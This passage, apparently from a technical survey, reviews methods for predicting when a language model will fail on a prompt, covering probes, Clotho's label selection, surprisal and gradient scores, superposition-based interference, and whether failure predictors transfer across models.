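| | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one answer per prompt | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.577 |
| Attention probe, one answer per prompt | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.622 |
| Attention probe, ten answers per prompt | 0.780 | 0.729 | 0.650 |

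Replacing the linear probe with an attention probe raised the average by 0.04 to 0.12 without any new runs. Soft targets added another 0.02 to 0.03 but needed ten times as many runs. A developer on a limited budget should try a better probe first. However, this linear probe is a weak baseline because it reads the last layer, which other researchers found to be a poor choice for some models.

The developer could also use the extra runs on new prompts. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove an upper bound on the probe's error in which the part due to noisy labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, where $nk$ is the total number of answers. Answering 5,000 prompts once therefore reduces that part as much as answering 500 prompts ten times. The rest of the error comes from having only a sample of all possible prompts, and more answers to the same prompts don't reduce it. By this reasoning, new prompts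 are the better choice when they are easy to obtain, and repeated answers make sense when prompts or reference answers are scarce.

The bound assumes that the model samples its answers at random. A temperature-zero answer gives a biased estimate of the error rate for some prompts, and adding prompts does not remove the bias. Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared ten sampled answers to each prompt with one temperature-zero answer, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of repetition from that of random sampling. They also did not test whether more prompts would have helped as much.

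Training a probe on soft targets from fewer than ten sampled answers may be no better than training it on a single answer. On HotpotQA, probes for Qwen2.5-7B trained on soft targets from three, five and ten answers had AUROCs of 0.525, 0.538 and 0.583. The probe trained on one temperature-zero answer per prompt scored 0.581 in the main results. The two sets of figures may not be fully comparable, since they differ for Llama-2-7B with ten answers (0.591 in one and 0.655 in the other).

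Soft targets made predictions worse on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attention probe's AUROC fell from 0.744 to 0.570. Miftakhova and Zaytsev recommend soft targets only for open-ended questions.

They also tried a target that needs only one run, the similarity in meaning between the temperature-zero answer and the reference answer. It averaged 0.620 on SQuAD, compared with 0.795 for the share of wrong answers in the same test. Similarity may work badly as a label because a wrong answer such as "1892" is close in meaning to the correct answer, "1882".

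### Clotho: choosing which prompts to label

Yoon and colleagues reduce the amount of labelling by choosing a few prompts carefully. Their method, Clotho, is for a developer who gives a model one fixed instruction, such as "fix the misspelt word", with thousands of inputs, but has not graded the model's answers.

The developer starts with about ten handmade inputs that the model mostly gets right. For each one, the software takes the hidden state of the last prompt token, two-thirds of the way up the model, and compresses it to about ten numbers. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the inputs on which the model succeeds:

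$$p(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

Each $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution with centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The density $p(h)$ is high where successes are common. The risk score for a new input is $-\log p(h)$, so inputs far from all known successes get the highest scores.

A mixture helps because successes can form several separate groups. Suppose the compressed hidden state is a single number, and the model's successes lie half near 0 and half near 10. Their average is 5, so a method that measures distance from the average would treat an input at 5 as safe. The mixture gives that input a low density and therefore a high risk.

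The software then picks ten more inputs to label, five whose cloud is least certain under the mixture and five that are farthest from everything already labelled. The target model answers each input ten times, and the input counts as a success if more than five answers are right. The software refits the mixture and repeats the process until it has 500 labelled inputs. Along the way, it adjusts the number of clouds and how far it compresses the hidden states.

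Yoon and colleagues tested Clotho with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on eight tasks, including spelling correction, repairing data files, finding bugs in code and classifying news. Clotho's AUROC averaged 0.716, compared with 0.655 for a method that uses a single cloud. Its scores ranged from 0.905 for Gemma on finding bugs to 0.571 for Mistral on labelling parts of speech.

The 500 labelled inputs were on average 5.4% of the inputs for a task, in collections that ranged from 6,000 to 20,518 inputs. In a collection of 100,000, they would be only 0.5%, but each combination of task and model would still require 500 labelled inputs and 5,000 answers.

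Many of those labels add little. Yoon and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between Clotho's scores and the model's success rate on each input. Averaged over the 24 combinations of task and model, it was 0.33 with 100 labels, 0.35 with 300 and 0.37 with 500. A plain mixture with fixed settings and randomly chosen inputs reached 0.30 with 500 labels, so choosing the settings and inputs carefully gave a better result with a fifth of the labels.

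Part of that gain comes from how Clotho chooses which inputs to label. With 500 labels, its method gave a correlation 16% higher than choosing at random. For Mistral, however, picking the inputs farthest from those already labelled worked about 10% better than Clotho's combination of two rules. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Mistral's successes form small, scattered groups because it fails more often, and that the mixture's uncertainty is a poor guide to finding them.

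The Clotho paper does not compare its method with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels. Clotho builds its density from successes alone and uses the labelled failures only to adjust its settings, whereas a probe learns from both. Since a difference-of-means probe needed only about 160 graded trivia questions, a simple probe might match Clotho using the same labels.

Each set of labels also works for only one task. Yoon and colleagues found the directions in which the hidden states of successful inputs vary most, then measured how well these directions separated successes from failures on the spelling task. The separation was 0.736 with directions from the spelling task and 0.314 with directions from news classification. An operator with eight tasks would therefore need about 4,000 labelled inputs and 40,000 answers for each model.

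### Likelihood, entropy and gradients of the prompt

Some signals come straight from the target model's processing of the prompt, with no labels and no fitted weights. The simplest is surprisal. For token $t_i$, which follows the tokens $t_{<i}$, it is

$$s(t_i) = -\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits. Averaging over the prompt gives its loss, which is low when the prompt's likelihood is high. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the tokens $w$ that could come next:

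$$H(t_i) = -\sum_{w} P(w \mid t_{<i})\,\log_2 P(w \mid t_{<i})$$

It is also 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, whichever of them the prompt actually contains.

Yoon and colleagues found that models did not generally do better on prompts to which they assigned a higher likelihood, though one might expect them to because such prompts resemble their training data. Across 24 combinations of task and model, the rank correlation between a prompt's average log-likelihood and the model's success rate ranged from −0.43 to 0.14. In 16 of the combinations it was negative, meaning that the model tended to do worse on likelier prompts.

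Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, propose a score based on gradients. Let $x$ be the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens (the lists of numbers that enter the first layer), joined into one long list. For every number in $x$, the gradient $p$ gives the rate at which the prompt's loss would change if that number increased slightly. After subtracting the average from each list to get $\bar x$ and $\bar p$, the software computes

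$$c = \frac{|\bar x \cdot \bar p|}{\lVert \bar x\rVert\,\lVert \bar p\rVert}$$

The score is 0 if the two lists are unrelated and 1 if one is a multiple of the other. Zhang and colleagues predict that failure is more likely when the score is low.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights and a backward pass, which traces the effect of every embedding on the loss back through all the layers. The backward pass takes roughly as much additional computation as the prefill.

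They tested the score on 500 undergraduate mathematics problems with one target model, a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek. Five language models judged whether each answer contained confident but false or unsupported claims. The table compares the gradient score with entropy, loss and the logit margin. The logit margin usually means the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely next tokens, and a small gap counts as a sign of risk. The first column of results includes only answers on which all the judges agreed. The second also counts an answer as a failure if at least 80% of the judges called it one.

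| Signal from the prompt | AUROC, unanimous judges (95% interval) | AUROC, at least 80% of judges (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low gradient score | 0.694 (0.58–0.79) | 0.696 (0.61–0.78) |
| Small logit margin | 0.685 (0.57–0.79) | 0.673 (0.59–0.75) |
| High entropy | 0.532 (0.44–0.63) | 0.502 (0.42–0.59) |
| High loss | 0.351 (0.25–0.46) | 0.326 (0.25–0.41) |

Entropy does about as well as guessing. The gradient score does best, but its interval overlaps almost completely with that of the logit margin, which needs no backward pass. The intervals are so wide that the smaller of the two groups probably contained only a few dozen answers.

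An AUROC well below 0.5 is still informative. Prompts with a high loss were less likely to lead to failure, so reversing that signal gives AUROCs of 0.649 and 0.674, not far behind the gradient score. But in Yoon and colleagues' experiments the direction changed between tasks, so an operator needs some graded answers to find the right one for a new task.

Likelihood and entropy measure how predictable a question's wording is, which is different from how hard the question is to answer, so a model can fail on a fluent prompt. "Find the number of positive integers less than 1000 that satisfy the following condition" is a standard phrase in mathematics competitions, so a model predicts almost every word of it, but the condition that follows may require an idea the model doesn't have. Conversely, "wat is captial of frnace" is full of improbable tokens but easy to answer. Zhang and colleagues explain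 the poor results of entropy and loss in much the same way.

Their own score comes from a theory modelled on the uncertainty principle in physics. They prove that, over a population of inputs, a model's sensitivity to small changes and a measure of how much the inputs vary cannot both be arbitrarily small. They interpret a weak relation between the embeddings and the gradient as a sign that the prompt leaves too many continuations open. The theorem does not show that such prompts lead to wrong answers, and they acknowledge that the gradient score is only a practical stand-in for the quantities in the theorem. Evidence that the score predicts failure therefore has to come from experiments, which so far cover one small model.

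In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the signals to choose among five wordings of each of 100 problems. The wording with the highest gradient score was among the best, according to the judges, in 83% of cases. Entropy barely predicts failure, yet choosing by it succeeded in 77% of cases, so many problems probably had several equally good wordings. The gradient score had a clearer advantage in the average gap in quality between the chosen wording and the best one, which was 0.433, compared with 0.591 for the logit margin and 0.636 for entropy.

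### Surprisal features on figurative language

Mi and colleagues argue that a single average over the prompt hides the places where a model misreads it. They test this on figurative language, where one phrase can decide the meaning of a sentence. Besides surprisal and entropy, they compute two further measures for every token. The contextual influence score is the amount by which a token helps the model predict the next one:

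$$\text{CIS}(t_i) = \log_2 P(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i}) - \log_2 P(t_{i+1} \mid t_{<i})$$

If the next token has a probability of 0.4 with $t_i$ in place and 0.1 without it, the score is 2 bits.

Confidence-weighted surprisal adds a penalty to ordinary surprisal:

$$\text{CWS}(t_i) = s(t_i) + \gamma \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log_2\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

$P$ is the model's prediction at that position. $Q$ is a reference prediction that gives 0.9 to the token that actually appears and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. The setting $\gamma$ controls the size of the penalty.

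For a given probability of the actual token, the formula gives a lower score when the model spreads its probability more widely, although Mi and colleagues intend this penalty to raise it. For example, if the vocabulary has four tokens and the actual token gets 0.25, the sum in the formula is 1.72 when the other three also get 0.25 each, and 2.91 when one of them gets the whole remaining 0.75. A wider spread lowers the sum because it equals a quantity that depends only on the actual token's probability, minus the entropy. The measure therefore adds little to surprisal and entropy. When Mi and colleagues removed each measure in turn, removing confidence-weighted surprisal made the least consistent difference.

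The experiments used five datasets. In DICE, the model decides whether an idiom is literal or figurative in a given sentence, and in MOH-X and TroFi it does the same for verbs. The other two datasets concern metonymy, in which a word stands for something related to it. In PUB 14, the model chooses what an expression such as "blue jacket" refers to (here, a sailor), and in ConMeC it decides whether a common noun such as "glass" is literal. The seven target models were from the Llama and Qwen families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

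Mi and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each target model's grades for 80% of the examples. The basic version uses the average and maximum of each measure over the sentence. The localised version adds features of the phrase in question, such as whether surprisal falls steadily through an idiom, as expected once the reader recognises it, or jumps at the end.

These extra features require someone to mark where the phrase begins and ends. The datasets include such marks, but a user's prompt normally doesn't. Mi and colleagues leave automatic marking to future work.

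They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts on which the model fails) and recall (the share of failures that the predictor flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is easy to misread because it depends on how often the model fails. A rule that flags every prompt has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the failure rate $e$, so its F1 is $2e/(1+e)$. The table's last column gives this value, calculated from each model's accuracy. The other columns show the neural network's results, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

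| Target model and dataset | Average log-likelihood | Whole-sentence features | With marked phrases | Flag every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, DICE | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MOH-X | 0.0 | 27.4 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TroFi | 1.1 | 33.3 | 49.4 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PUB 14 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ConMeC | 72.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
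| Qwen2.5 14B, DICE | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MOH-X | 0.0 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TroFi | 0.0 | 26.1 | 35.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, PUB 14 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ConMeC | 0.0 | 33.5 | 40.4 | 54.8 |

The new features usually beat average log-likelihood for the larger model, and marked phrases help further on four of its five datasets. But the best version of the method beats flagging every prompt by more than one point in only four of 35 cases (seven models on five datasets), all on DICE. The clearest gain is for Llama 3.2 3B, and average log-likelihood already captures most of it. Some of the highest scores come from models that nearly always fail. Llama 3.2 1B gets 97.8% of ConMeC wrong, so flagging every prompt scores 98.9, the same as the whole-sentence features.

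The features may still be useful even if F1 is low. A score of 0 means that the classifier caught no failures at its chosen threshold, which can easily happen when a model is usually right. A lower threshold would catch more failures, and at the lowest threshold the classifier would flag every prompt and match the last column. Mi and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would measure how well the features rank prompts across all thresholds.

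### What "training-free" can mean

The gradient score and prompt entropy are training-free in that they don't require fitting weights to the target model's grades. An operator who wants to act on them still has to make several choices, most of which require labels.

Scores that use hidden states require a choice of layer. Yoon and colleagues chose two-thirds depth after plotting the hidden states of inputs that Llama had passed and failed, so they needed labels before fitting anything. The average correlation was 12.5% lower at half depth and 38.8% lower at one-third. Concept geometry also fits no weights, but it uses a validation set to choose its layer. Prompt loss doesn't require choosing a layer, but the direction of its relationship to failure has to be checked for each task.

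An operator who wants to reject prompts also needs a threshold, and the formula doesn't supply one, because a gradient score of 0.02 doesn't mean a 2% risk. The operator can test a threshold by grading a random sample of the answers to accepted prompts. If the sample has 59 answers and all are right, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because a model with a 5% error rate would get 59 in a row right only about 5% of the time ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$). Establishing an error rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 answers, all correct. The sample has to be larger if any answer is wrong or if the operator tries several thresholds on the same answers.

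Turning the score into a probability with Platt scaling also takes labels, but far fewer than training a probe with thousands of weights, because Platt scaling fits a curve with only a few parameters. Like the threshold, the fitted curve may stop being accurate when the target model or the mix of prompts changes.

A label-free method can reduce the number of answers that need labels from thousands to perhaps a few hundred. It needs no threshold or calibration if the operator only wants to rank prompts, for example to decide which ones a human reviewer should read first. The operator still has to know whether high or low scores indicate risk.

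## Predicting failures from concepts before a prompt is written

Surprisal, entropy and the gradient score all require a finished prompt. A developer planning tests doesn't have the prompts yet and may not be able to afford all of them. For example, asking about 1,000 facts in ten languages takes 10,000 questions that someone has to translate, put to the model and grade. Lu and colleagues use the model's hidden states for the separate parts to rank such combinations by how likely the model is to fail on them, a task they call Adversarial Concept Search. The developer can then write the riskiest questions first. Their method belongs to one of the rare rows in the earlier table of eight combinations.

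### Features that share directions

A feature here is a property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, that the model represents as a direction in its hidden states. When several features are present, the model adds their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A 3,000-dimensional space has room for only 3,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably has to represent many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

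*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one direction also picks up about 31% of its neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees). This unwanted contribution is called interference. It does little harm here because the features rarely occur together and because a nonlinear step after the readout filters out small amounts.

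A prompt that combines two concepts removes the first of these protections, since both concepts are present by design. Even so, overlap doesn't have to cause errors. If two features have directions separated by any angle $\theta$ above zero, and the hidden state contains no noise, a decoder given both directions can subtract the overlap exactly. If there is noise, the decoder multiplies it by $1/\sin\theta$, which is 1.02 at 80 degrees, 2 at 30 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees.

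Lu and colleagues assume that a real model's later layers decode imperfectly, and they prove an upper bound on the resulting error. For a linear decoder that differs slightly from the ideal one, the bound is higher when the directions of the features present are close together. The bound doesn't establish that real models make such errors.

How much information is lost also depends on the type of decoder. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. Researchers don't know which kind of decoder best describes a large language model. The theory therefore gives a reason to look for a link between angles and failures, but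 experiments have to show whether there is one.

### The interference score

For a combination of concepts $C$, let $S$ be the set of relevant features and $a_i$ the direction of feature $i$. Lu and colleagues define compositional interference as

$$\text{CI}(C) = \max_{i \in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} \lvert\cos(a_i, a_j)\rvert$$

The sum measures how much feature $i$ overlaps with all the others, and the maximum picks out the feature with the most overlap. Dividing by the number of features keeps the score from rising just because a combination has more features.

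With two features, the score is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. At 80 degrees the cosine is 0.174 and the score is 0.09. At 30 degrees the cosine is 0.866 and the score is 0.43, so the second combination ranks as riskier. The score is not a probability of failure, and for two features it can't exceed 0.5.

A language such as Spanish does not correspond to a single direction, so Lu and colleagues represent it by a set of directions $b_1, \dots, b_r$, all at right angles, along which the hidden states of Spanish text vary most. The cosines between these directions are zero, and the score for a fact with direction $a_q$ reduces to

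$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \lvert\cos(a_q, b_k)\rvert$$

This sum is not quite the angle between the fact and the language. Suppose $r = 2$ and the fact lies entirely in the plane of the two directions. The sum is then 1 when the fact points along one direction and 1.41 when it points halfway between them, even though it overlaps fully with the plane in both cases.

### Tests on commands, two-hop questions and languages

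SCAN is a synthetic set of commands, such as "jump left twice", that a model must translate into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained 24 small models from scratch, with hidden states of 8 to 64 numbers and training sets that covered between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. They computed each command's interference from the average hidden states of its words in other commands. In 21 of the 24 models, commands with higher interference had more errors. The link was statistically significant in 20 models but weak; the strongest correlation between a command's interference and whether the model got it right was −0.28. The three exceptions were models that got at least 99.5% of the commands right, which left few errors to predict.

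The second test used Llama 3.2 3B and two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Each combines two single questions, in this case "author of 1984" and "birthyear of George Orwell". Lu and colleagues kept only cases in which the model answered both single questions correctly, so that any error came from combining them. They computed the interference between the hidden states at the last token of each single question. When they sorted the two-step questions into bins by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855.

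That figure makes the score look more accurate than it is for a single question. Each bin averages over many questions, which removes most of the variation that interference doesn't explain. For individual questions, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.21. Qwen2.5 14B, which failed on 60% of the questions, had almost the same correlation. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62 if its scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. For a third model, OLMo 7B, the correlation was −0.15, or an AUROC of about 0.60. The score can help a developer find a group of questions that is harder than average, but it predicts poorly whether the model will fail on any one of them.

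In the third test, the model had to recall facts in ten languages. The hidden states for each fact came from the English question, and those for each language came from general web text. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged questions that the model actually fails as the flagging threshold moves from strict to lenient. A random ranking would score the same as the model's failure rate, which is shown in brackets.

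| Language | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.419 (0.219) | 0.380 (0.316) | 0.242 (0.217) |
| Russian | 0.495 (0.331) | 0.870 (0.717) | 0.575 (0.400) |
| Japanese | 0.697 (0.610) | 0.412 (0.398) | 0.372 (0.309) |
| Korean | 0.769 (0.710) | 0.635 (0.528) | 0.550 (0.422) |
| Chinese | 0.650 (0.587) | 0.663 (0.588) | 0.226 (0.237) |

Ranking by interference beats ranking at random in 29 of the 30 model-language pairs, including those for the five languages not shown, and the gain is statistically significant in 28. The gain varies a lot, and for Llama 3.2 3B the same bell-curve estimate gives AUROCs from about 0.55 for Chinese and Korean to 0.70 for Dutch.

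The score fails only for Chinese on Qwen2.5 14B, where it does slightly worse than chance. The method assumes that the model retrieves a fact in an English-centred form and then expresses it in the target language. Qwen's training data includes a large amount of Chinese text, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese, though they did not test this. If they are right, the angle between the English fact and the Chinese directions would be unrelated to the errors, and the score should become less useful as developers train models on more text in each language.

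Predictions for whole topics are less reliable. A developer might want to know, before choosing any particular fact, whether a model is worse at capitals than at birth dates in Korean. Within each language, Lu and colleagues compared the interference for 20 topics with the model's accuracy on them. The correlation was significant in five of the ten languages (Dutch, Spanish, Hungarian, Ukrainian and Korean). In another version of the analysis, which used a different correlation measure, it was significant in Japanese, Russian and Korean, so Korean was the only language with a significant correlation in both. For two-hop questions, the correlation across groups of tasks was −0.61 for Llama 3.2 3B but not significant for the other two models.

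### Can anyone name the concepts in advance?

In all three tests, the dataset supplied the concepts. SCAN has a fixed vocabulary, and the language test is a grid of facts and languages. Many real requests have no agreed list of concepts. A user might ask a model to rewrite a rental contract clause to favour the tenant while still complying with local law. A developer could divide this request into legal drafting, tenancy and a jurisdiction, or into different concepts, and each division would give a different score.

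Even for two-hop questions, whoever computes the score must already know the answer to the first part, because the second part names it (here, George Orwell). This is fine when building a test from a database of facts, but it would be an obstacle to monitoring users' questions.

The method also covers only one source of failure. Lu and colleagues keep only the cases in which the model handles both parts, which excludes questions that the model gets wrong because it lacks a fact. They also found that interference predicted errors less well for the shortest SCAN commands, which combine two concepts. Many of these errors came from misusing a single word, such as producing three jumps for "jump twice". A developer who wants to anticipate all of a model's failures would also have to test the parts separately.

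### Do the hidden states of the parts stand for the features?

Nobody can observe a language model's features directly, so Lu and colleagues use hidden states as substitutes. A hidden state also reflects the prompt's format, subject and kind of task, and these can dominate the angle between two hidden states. Suppose two prompts each express one feature, the features have perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the prompts share a background of (10, 10). The hidden states are then (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are only about 5 degrees apart. Subtracting the background restores the right angle.

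The method groups similar hidden states into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average. For the two-hop questions on Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between interference and performance on individual questions is −0.21 with this step and +0.18 without it. The positive correlation would mean that the model does better on questions with more interference.

The result changes sign with the subtraction, so it needs other support. When Lu and colleagues looked only at questions whose parts came from the same pair of clusters, higher interference went with lower accuracy even without the subtraction. The subtraction therefore seems to make scores comparable between clusters rather than create the effect. They had identified the clusters by looking at plots of the hidden states, so their choices could have favoured the hypothesis. For the additional models, they used an automatic clustering method,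 and the correlations for individual questions were again negative.

Angles also may not have a fixed meaning, because a model's later weights can compensate for a change in them. Elhage and colleagues point out that a developer could apply a linear transformation to a set of word embeddings and build the reverse transformation into the weights that follow, leaving the model's behaviour exactly the same. But a transformation that keeps (1, 0) where it is and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a 90-degree angle into a 45-degree one, so two models that fail on exactly the same prompts could have different interference scores. Angles may still carry information in real models, because training doesn't choose transformations arbitrarily and any noise added after the transformation would affect the two models differently. The theory doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be checked for each model.

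Near-right angles are weak evidence by themselves, because two random directions in 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, which puts them within about a degree of a right angle. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of earlier work on how models represent categories, reports that the right angles found in that work occur practically everywhere, including where they should not. Lu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing whether differences in angle predict errors, instead of treating right angles as a finding.

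### Does interference cause the errors?

Some other property of a prompt could produce both the small angles and the errors. In SCAN, that property could be length, since longer commands contain more concepts and more chances to make a mistake. When Lu and colleagues compared only commands of the same length, the link with interference mostly remained. In the language test, a language that resembles English or has more training text could differ in both geometry and accuracy, so Lu and colleagues compared facts only within each language. When they pooled all the languages and topics, the correlation was only weakly negative.

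These checks leave other explanations open. Keeping only facts that the model recalls in English removes the facts it lacks, but not those it can barely recall. A little-known birth date may be harder to recall in Korean than a famous one, and the probe experiments suggested that hidden states also reflect how famous a person is. The main comparison is with a random ranking. A harder test would compare interference with an assessor that reads the English question, or with the model's confidence in its English answer. Both are available before anyone writes the Korean prompt.

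A small angle between two concepts' directions may also mean that the concepts are of the same kind. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) reports that concepts from different attributes, such as "blue" and "cube", are roughly at right angles, while concepts from the same attribute, such as "red" and "green", are not. An object can be both blue and a cube, but it can't be both red and green all over. A model might do badly on combinations of similar concepts because the combinations are rare in its training data or the concepts are easy to mix up, whether or not their directions interfere.

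The SCAN models trained on more of the distinct commands had directions closer to right angles and made fewer errors. This fits the interference account, but training on more combinations could also have separated the directions and improved accuracy by different routes.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a helpful kind of overlap, constructive interference, in which features that tend to occur together have overlapping directions and strengthen each other's signals. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes overlap caused by limited space from overlap that reflects real relations between concepts. Lu and colleagues' formula counts both kinds as a risk. For OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy did not rise steadily within about the first 10% of the ranking, and Lu and colleagues suggest constructive interference as a possible reason. This is a problem for a developer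 with a small budget, who would write prompts from that part of the ranking.

The direct way to test for a causal effect is to change the angle between two concepts inside a model, keep everything else fixed, and measure whether errors on their combination become more or less common. Shi and colleagues argue that, for features in general, reading a property from hidden states shows that it is present, but a claim about what it does needs an intervention. The experiments on interference so far measure correlations, which are enough for choosing test prompts but give little assurance that the ranking will hold for a different task or model.

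### Compared with methods that need the combined prompt

Lu and colleagues identify two earlier methods that also predict how well a model combines concepts. An and Du predict accuracy on new SCAN commands, and Blum and colleagues predict whether a model can use in one language what it has learned in another. Both methods need hidden states from examples that already combine the concepts. For 1,000 facts and ten languages, that could require thousands of translated questions, whereas measuring interference requires 1,000 English questions and some ordinary text in each language.

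The saving is smaller than this suggests, because the 10% validation set used to choose the layer consists of combined prompts with graded answers. The developer in this example would still have to translate and grade 1,000 questions. Lu and colleagues use the same set to decide how many directions represent a language. For Llama 3.2 3B, the selected layers were close to the middle in both tasks (12 of 27 for languages and 13 of 27 for two-hop questions), so a developer might be able to reuse a layer from one task in another. For Qwen2.5 14B, however, it was layer 37 of 48. Nobody has yet tested whether a layer chosen for one task works for a new one.

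Methods that run the combined prompt can be much more accurate. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) first locate the part of the hidden state that carries an intermediate result. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and must work out which of the two positions holds the right name. They then copy this part of the hidden state from the run on a new prompt into runs on other prompts that the model answers correctly, and check whether the output changes as it should.

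On sentences with names from another language, their method reached an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.607 for a probe on the last prompt token. It was the best method in eight of ten tests on altered prompts, all with Llama 3 8B. It requires the model's output, several extra runs per prompt and knowledge of how the model solves the task, so it can check an answer but can't predict a failure in advance. When Huang and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the parts of the hidden state that affect the answer, these usually worked better on altered prompts than probes on other parts. This is a reason to expect an interference score based on features with a known causal role to do better than one based on whole hidden states.

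It is unclear whether the method would work on frontier models, because the largest model tested has 14 billion parameters. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes interference in toy networks as growing from slight to substantial as compression increases. Larger models have more dimensions, so they might have less interference, unless they also store more features. On two-hop questions, the correlation showed no sign of weakening with size. It was about as strong for Qwen2.5 14B as for Llama 3.2 3B, although the two models also differ in their training data. A stronger model would also combine most simple facts correctly, so the developer would need harder combinations, whose parts may be more difficult to name.

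## Whether one predictor can serve several models

An interference score comes from one model's hidden states, so a developer who switches models has to compute it again. Most probes and assessors are also tied to one model, and replacing them requires grading the new model's answers as well. Whether one predictor can serve several models depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts.

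### One difficulty per prompt, one ability per model

The Rasch model, which comes from the study of exams, describes the case that suits a shared predictor best. It gives each test-taker (here, a language model) one number for ability and each prompt one number for difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

When the two numbers are equal, the chance of success is one half. The table gives the chances for a weaker and a stronger model on three prompts.

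| Difficulty of the prompt | Weaker model (ability 0) | Stronger model (ability 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The order of the prompts is the same for both models, and would be the same for any two models, whatever their abilities. If real models behaved like this, an operator could use one list of difficulties to rank prompts for every model, and would need a model's ability only to convert difficulties into probabilities of success. For a success rate of at least 90%, ability has to exceed difficulty by at least 2.2, so the operator could give the weaker model prompts with difficulties up to −2.2 and the stronger model prompts with difficulties up to −0.2.

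A new language model would need only enough graded answers to estimate its ability. Suppose it gets two of the three prompts in the table right. The best estimate is the ability at which the three predicted probabilities add up to two, which is about 2.1. The estimate is the same whichever two prompts it got right, even if it failed the easiest one. The Rasch model attributes such a failure to chance, although it may be a weakness specific to that language model.

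### When models fail on different prompts

Suppose model A fails on prompts 1 and 2, model B fails on prompts 3 and 4, and each answers the other two correctly. A's AUROC is the share of pairs in which prompt 3 or 4 ranks above prompt 1 or 2. B's AUROC is the share of the same four pairs in which prompt 1 or 2 ranks higher. Any single ranking orders each pair correctly for exactly one of the models, so the two AUROCs sum to 1. If the ranking is 3, 1, 4, 2, from most to least likely to be answered correctly, A's AUROC is 0.75 and B's is 0.25.

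Here the Rasch model assigns both models the same ability and all four prompts the same difficulty, so it predicts 0.5 for each model on every prompt. Two model-specific predictors could each reach an AUROC of 1.

### How much coding agents' failures have in common

Difficulty shared across models explains most of the failures in a set of 3,492 coding runs analyzed by Shi and Assunção. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, attempted each of the 500 issues (bug reports and requests from real software projects) in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified once. The models failed in 994 of the runs.

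Shi and Assunção's predictors use the commands, tool outputs and reasoning from the first 10, 20 or 40 steps of a run. The experiment is relevant to whether a predictor has to be specific to one model, although it doesn't test prediction before a run. They compared the predictors with two scores that don't depend on the run: the issue's difficulty, measured as the share of 16 other models that failed on it, and the overall failure rate of the model that made the run.

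The table gives the AUROC for the 2,840 runs that were still running after 20 steps. The last column uses only pairs of runs by different models on the same issue.

| Score | All pairs | Pairs on the same issue |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the issue | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Overall failure rate of the model | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Difficulty and failure rate together | 0.929 | 0.718 |
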